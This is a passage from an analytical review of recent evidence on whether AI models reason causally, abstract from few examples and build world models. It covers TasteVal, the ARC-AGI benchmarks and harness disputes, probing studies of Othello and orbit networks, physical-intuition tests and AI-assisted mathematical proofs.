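The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Okumura replied to the model's advice with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." This restored most of the caution, although the sentence named no particular problem. The models could evidently recognise these problems but didn't mention them when asked for a plan.

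How cautious the answers were depended heavily on the exact request. Nearly all the cautious practical answers were responses to the prompt about the firm with the faster reports, which asked how the managers should judge the case. The other five prompts asked for things like a proposal or an explanation for a meeting, and only one answer in 200 to those was cautious.

The academic prompt and the follow-up both mention causal relationships, so the comparison partly measures whether models follow an instruction to think about causes. The follow-up might also make models doubt well-supported causal claims, but Okumura didn't test this with a case that had strong evidence, such as a randomised trial.

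### Choosing experiments in AI research

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments on eight AI research problems for which nobody knows the best solution. The problems included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

Jaffe and Sherburn separated choosing experiments from programming. The model under test, the "Researcher", describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single chip and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. The 24 human experts had the same assistant and limits. At least two of them attempted each problem, and the best attempt served as the standard.

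The researchers measured efficiency by chip time, so a model that needed 20 hours of it to reach a result was twice as efficient as the best expert if that expert needed 40. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human run, including the expert's pay.

Among the leading models, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results has kept doubling every 14.6 months. The difference matters for forecasts of AI progress because choosing experiments more efficiently has the same effect as having more chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent efficiency trend into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a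 naive extrapolation.

Models were still worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much scores varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Real research often lacks a clear score, and when the scoring method was hidden on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance.

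Researchers also don't choose their own problem in the test, although choosing one is a large part of research. In a separate benchmark called TASTE, Anthropic asked safety researchers which of two research proposals they preferred. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time, so experts often disagree about what is worth studying.

### Does choosing good experiments require causal reasoning?

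There are three reasons to count TasteVal as evidence of causal reasoning. Every experiment is an intervention, most of the AI problems in it had no published solution to copy, and an efficient researcher has to predict which changes are worth trying.

But a system can find improvements without understanding why they work. The simple program in ACED fixed over half the systems by trying likely controls and keeping what helped. TasteVal also scores results without requiring explanations, so a model could do well by remembering which methods had worked on similar problems, and AI research is unusually well documented. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final solutions and found that all tuned, combined or modified known methods. The experts' solutions didn't include any new inventions either.

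Another of their tests comes closer to measuring causal reasoning. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the results of earlier ones. Predicting the effect of an untried change belongs to the second level of Pearl's ladder. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score will stay the same and the best accuracy that random variation allows. But familiarity with similar experiments could partly explain this result too.

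Tests that require the right explanation are better evidence. GPT-5 did well when it had to name the objects and the rule that switched on a machine, and it could hardly have looked up the answer. The ACED results show that finding the right explanation becomes much harder in a larger system. Across all the models, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation of the cause.

### Training models to reason about causes

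Training on causal questions can teach a model the wording of a test, as happened with Corr2Cause. Training examples are also scarce, because experiments are expensive and nobody can observe what would have happened if a patient had received a different drug.

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) avoids the shortage by having a language model write artificial causal systems as computer programs. The model adds one variable at a time, and the software checks that each new version still works. Running the program gives the right answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual. A model can also translate the program into ordinary language, so that questions written in words have known answers too. The variables have meaningless four-letter names, so the model being trained can't rely on facts it learned earlier.

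The method also works in reverse, turning existing medical knowledge into a program. Here too, building the program one variable at a time helps: a small Qwen model correctly converted a stroke severity scale in 52 of 100 attempts this way, compared with 20 when it wrote the whole program at once.

Astorga and colleagues found that models trained on the meaningless systems gave better answers about medical systems they hadn't seen and did better on tests that other researchers had built. The trained models also outperformed larger untrained ones from the same family. These gains can't come from memorising medical facts, since the training systems contained none.

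However, each question gives the model a complete description of the causal system. The model learns to calculate the consequences of known causes, which is one part of causal reasoning. It doesn't practise finding unknown causes, choosing experiments or recognising when the evidence is insufficient, which were the main weaknesses models showed in ACED and CausalDS.

Jhaveri and colleagues more directly trained models to choose experiments. They had models play the number game with prompts that encouraged them to seek counterexamples, then trained models to behave that way without the prompts. The trained models also became better at finding out which objects set off a machine and at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. The machine game is fairly similar to the number game, since both have a hidden rule and yes-or-no results, so the improvement in mathematics is more surprising.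 Both training studies came out months before ACED, so they couldn't test whether such gains would help an agent repair a greenhouse.

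## Abstraction from few examples and models of the world

Besides causal reasoning, the sceptics of 2024 said AI models lacked abstraction from limited data, flexible predictive world models, and common sense. These abilities overlap. For example, someone who works out how an unfamiliar machine behaves after a few tries has found a rule, built a model of the machine, and learned what causes what.

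### An ARC-AGI puzzle

The best-known test of abstraction is ARC-AGI, which François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after the same hidden change. The solver has to apply that change to a new grid. Here is a very small invented example, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
         Example 1      Example 2      Test
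Before   1 1 0 0        0 0 6 0        8 0 0 0
         0 1 0 0        0 6 6 0        0 0 4 4
         0 0 0 2        3 0 0 0        0 0 4 0

After    2 2 0 0        0 0 3 0        ?
         0 2 0 0        0 3 3 0
         0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
```

In both examples, the shape takes the colour of the single cell, which then disappears. Applying this rule to the test gives the same shape made of 8s. From the first example alone, a solver might instead guess that the shape's number goes up by one, but the second example rules that out because 6 turns into 3.

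Real puzzles have larger grids and less obvious rules, but solving them requires only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles helps less than memorisation does on most tests.

### Scores on the first two versions

Larger language models made little progress on the first version for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* puts the cost of the cheaper setting at $27 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize foundation to run the tests. o3's result led Bengio to add a note to his 2025 report.

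ARC Prize concluded that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced this result. Models that answer without a reasoning stage were still doing poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. On this test, the sceptics were right that scaling up the old kind of model would not supply the ability, though they were wrong if they expected the missing idea to take many years to find.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. At least two people solved each puzzle, and the average tester solved about 60%, but o3 managed only about 3%. The best entry in that year's contest reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest in December 2026 with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on this version and 98.5% on the first.

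Contest entries must run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a compressed open model and four graphics chips. Several agents separately write programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid and test them on the examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

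### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nothing explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment.

The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions it uses. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public try the games. It originally set the standard for each level at the second-best human result, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could determine that result. The standard is now the median number of actions among people who completed the level. This is easier to meet than the original standard but still harder than matching the typical player, because the median excludes everyone who gave up.

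The best verified score at launch was 0.51%. By November, several models were close to 100%, but only in one of two set-ups:

| Model | Standard set-up | Company's own set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

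The difference is in the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other also keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score, and many reports compared it with the older model's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even when its reasoning setting was "none", so keeping track of earlier moves mattered more than thinking longer about each one.

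OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard harness.

In the company's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But it was far more expensive than people. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one completed. The same money would have paid for over a thousand completed games, many times more than the test contains.

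### Is the ability missing, or has the target moved?

ARC Prize designs each version of its benchmark to be easy for people and hard for current AI, so low AI scores at launch are partly a result of the design. Whether a low score also shows that AI lacks an ability depends on what changed between versions.

The second version of the benchmark was a fair test of the original claim because it kept the same format and people could still solve its tasks. But o3's score fell from 76% on the first version to about 3% on the second, so its ability to find rules from a few examples was evidently much narrower than the first score had suggested.

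The third version tests more than abstraction. Players also have to explore, guess the goal, plan and remember what they have tried, and a system that is excellent at abstraction can fail at any of these. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. Forgetting explained a good part of the second result, so the low score did not prove that models still couldn't abstract.

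ARC Prize responds to complaints about its standard harness with the reasonable argument that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down, as a person with a notebook would. The best score with the standard harness is 81%, so a gap remains by that measure. But the gap is in managing memory, which the sceptics of 2024 did not list as a weakness.

AI systems have also reached 85% sooner on each successive test. They took about five years on the first, at most fifteen months on the second, and less than six months on the third in the more favourable harness.

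High scores are also imperfect evidence of abstraction. ARC Prize found that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt didn't mention it, so the model had probably seen many such puzzles in training. Systems that can do little besides these puzzles can also score fairly well. Faisal reports that a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13.33% on the public puzzles with a program that has no neural network and costs $0.000035 per puzzle.

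A right answer can also come from an unintended rule. In 2025, Beger and colleagues, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, asked people and models to state the rules they had used on simpler puzzles of this kind. When the grids were given as text, o3 matched or beat people on the answers, but its stated rules relied on surface features more often than people's did and captured the intended idea less often. "Add one to the number" in the example above is a rule of that sort. In August 2026, Mitchell was still arguing in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* that AI doesn't think or reason as people do.

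Chollet has changed his forecast more than his theory. In the abstract for *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization", and he expected progress to come from systems that adapt to each new problem. After GPT-6 Astra's results, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The two views are consistent because reasoning models adapt in roughly the way he thought necessary.

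ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not call Astra AGI. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang have said that AGI is here. Neither gave a definition, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes, so their claim is harder to test than ARC Prize's.

### Finding a board inside a network

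To win at an unfamiliar game, a player needs some idea of what each move will do. The theorems about capable agents imply that their behaviour contains a model of the effects of their actions, but they don't show where the model is or what form it takes. Researchers have looked for such models inside neural networks, starting with networks trained on board games.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on records of Othello games. The records were lists of moves such as "D3, C5", with no description of a board. The model learned to produce a legal next move almost every time. It still did so when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so the model wasn't simply recalling games.

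They then looked for the board in two steps:

1. **Read it.** They trained a second, small network called a probe to guess what was on each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong on less than 2% of squares.
2. **Change it.** They altered the activity until the probe reported a different board, with one disc flipped from black to white. Then they checked which moves the Othello network predicted.

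The predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that could never arise in a real game.

The second step makes the result convincing. A probe can pick up information that the network holds but never uses, just as the number of fire engines at a fire carries information about the damage without causing it. Changing the activity is an intervention on the network, so it shows that the network's choice of moves depends on that information.

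Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that the network stored each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, which made the board much easier to read and change. Other researchers who analyzed the network's inner workings found many separate rules of thumb, each covering certain patterns of moves, rather than a single procedure for updating the board. Together, such rules can produce a nearly perfect board in ordinary games and still fail in unusual ones.

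Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a network can give valid directions while its model of the world is wrong. They trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan until nearly all of its directions were valid, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the network's accuracy fell to about 67%, whereas someone with an accurate map would have taken detours.

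### Orbits without gravitation

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts planets' orbits well has learned why the planets move as they do. They trained a network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the rest of each orbit very accurately.

Newton's law gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them:

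F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

A network that had organised its knowledge around masses and distances should need only a little extra training to predict this force. Vafa's team gave the network that training, but it predicted the force poorly. They also used a program that searches for the formula best fitting a set of numbers. The formula it found for the network's predicted forces was nonsensical and changed with the sample of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned many local rules of thumb for continuing an orbit.

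Johannes Kepler could describe the orbits of planets before anyone knew the law behind them. Knowing the law helps when the question changes, because Newton's law also covers a falling apple or a spacecraft, while a rule for continuing ellipses doesn't. For a model of medicine or the economy, the new question would typically be what happens after somebody intervenes.

The experiment tests only what the network learns easily with a little extra training, so it could miss information about masses that the network holds in a less accessible form. The network was also small and received only positions. Vafa's team also gave positions and some of the forces to general-purpose models, including o3, and these failed to find the law too, although any of them could have stated it. But those models date from the first half of 2025.

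### World models written as programs

The clearest newer evidence comes from models that write their world model down. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema that makes a language model treat each game as a physicist would:

1. Decide which parts of the grid are objects and what about them can change.
2. Write a program that predicts the next grid from the current one and an action.
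3. Compare its predictions with everything seen so far, and correct the program where they differ.
4. Use the program to plan, act on the plan, and return to step 3 after a surprise.

With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% with the standard harness. A combination of two Claude models reached 99%. Games with low scores got a second run and the better score counted, which helped somewhat but can't account for most of the gap between 13% and 95%.

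GPT-6 Astra did something similar without a harness that required it. ARC Prize found that it kept notes on the objects, the rules and the steps of its plan in a shorthand it had made up for the game. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze and later added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it saw.

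These programs are world models in the ordinary sense, since they predict the results of different actions. They also avoid the problem with the orbit network, because a written rule can be checked against all the observations, and a short rule that reproduces them all is more likely to hold in the next level than a set of rules that each fit only some of them. Case and Danger's search for short programs likewise recovered known equations in physics and biology from a few noisy measurements.

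Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called Astra's behaviour "extraordinarily vindicating". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

There is already some evidence on that question. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and no element of chance, and a player can test almost any idea at once. In ACED-Repair, the test with the failing greenhouse, the data are noisy and experiments are limited, and Astra fixed and explained fewer than half of the systems. It can therefore learn cause and effect quickly where every experiment gives a clean answer, and much less reliably where experiments are scarce and the results need statistics. (Astra's limited memory of earlier experiments in ACED explains part of the gap.)

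### Physical common sense

Most people know that a ball that rolls behind a sofa still exists and that a full glass will spill if it tips over. ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests such everyday physical knowledge, because its games have invented rules.

Psychologists study the same knowledge in babies, who look longer at events that should be impossible. Bordes and colleagues (2025), at Meta, adapted the idea in *IntPhys 2*. A model watches computer-generated videos and has to tell possible scenes from impossible ones, in which an object vanishes, changes or passes through something solid. People were nearly always right, while most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

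In another test, Physics-IQ, Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed events such as falling dominoes and mixing liquids, gave video generators the first three seconds, and compared the generated continuations with the real footage. A score of 100% means that a continuation is as close to the original as a second filming of the same event. The best generator scored about 30%. OpenAI's Sora scored only about 10%, although its videos were among the most realistic-looking.

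Kang and colleagues (2024) found one reason such systems fail. They trained video generators on simulated moving shapes, then showed them new combinations of colour, size, speed and shape. The generators tended to copy the most similar training example, and they gave colour more weight than shape when matching. An object could therefore turn into a different shape that had appeared in the same colour during training. Like the orbit network, these systems had learned to continue familiar scenes.

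These results all predate 2026, and scores on other tests have risen greatly since then, so the results are weak evidence about the newest models. The February 2026 safety report still listed counting objects and reasoning about physical space among the weaknesses of leading systems. Physical common sense therefore has the least evidence of success of any ability on the sceptics' list, but the evidence that models fail at it is also the oldest.

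### What the mathematical proofs show

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old open problem about networks of points and lines. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids acted on by an outside force. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

These results refute the claim that language models can only recombine what they have read. No one had written the proofs down, though many excellent mathematicians had looked for them. Even if each step used known methods, the same is true of most human proofs. The Riemann proof is less clear evidence about AI alone, because a mathematician took part and the credit for its ideas is hard to divide.

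Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the proofs as the work of systems that can exhaustively explore a problem once someone has stated it formally. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will check for an "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas instead of known ones. Here the standard for invention does seem to have changed, since forecasters who doubted in 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem often said that such problems needed new concepts. ARC Prize will have to explain what counts as invention if the solutions no longer do.

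The proofs are weaker evidence about causal reasoning. A proof starts from agreed assumptions, and a computer can check every step, so a system can try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail. A computer can't check an answer about the kidney-stone table this way, because the right answer depends on facts that aren't in the table.

Part of causal reasoning is deduction, though. Once the causal structure is given, calculating a treatment's effect is mathematics, and so is determining whether the data are sufficient to calculate it. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should be able to do the algebra. In CausalDS, models often answered that an effect could be calculated when it couldn't. Such errors are more likely to come from a missed assumption or a bias toward giving an answer than from faulty algebra.

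Being better at mathematics doesn't make a model better at everything else. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index. It scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.
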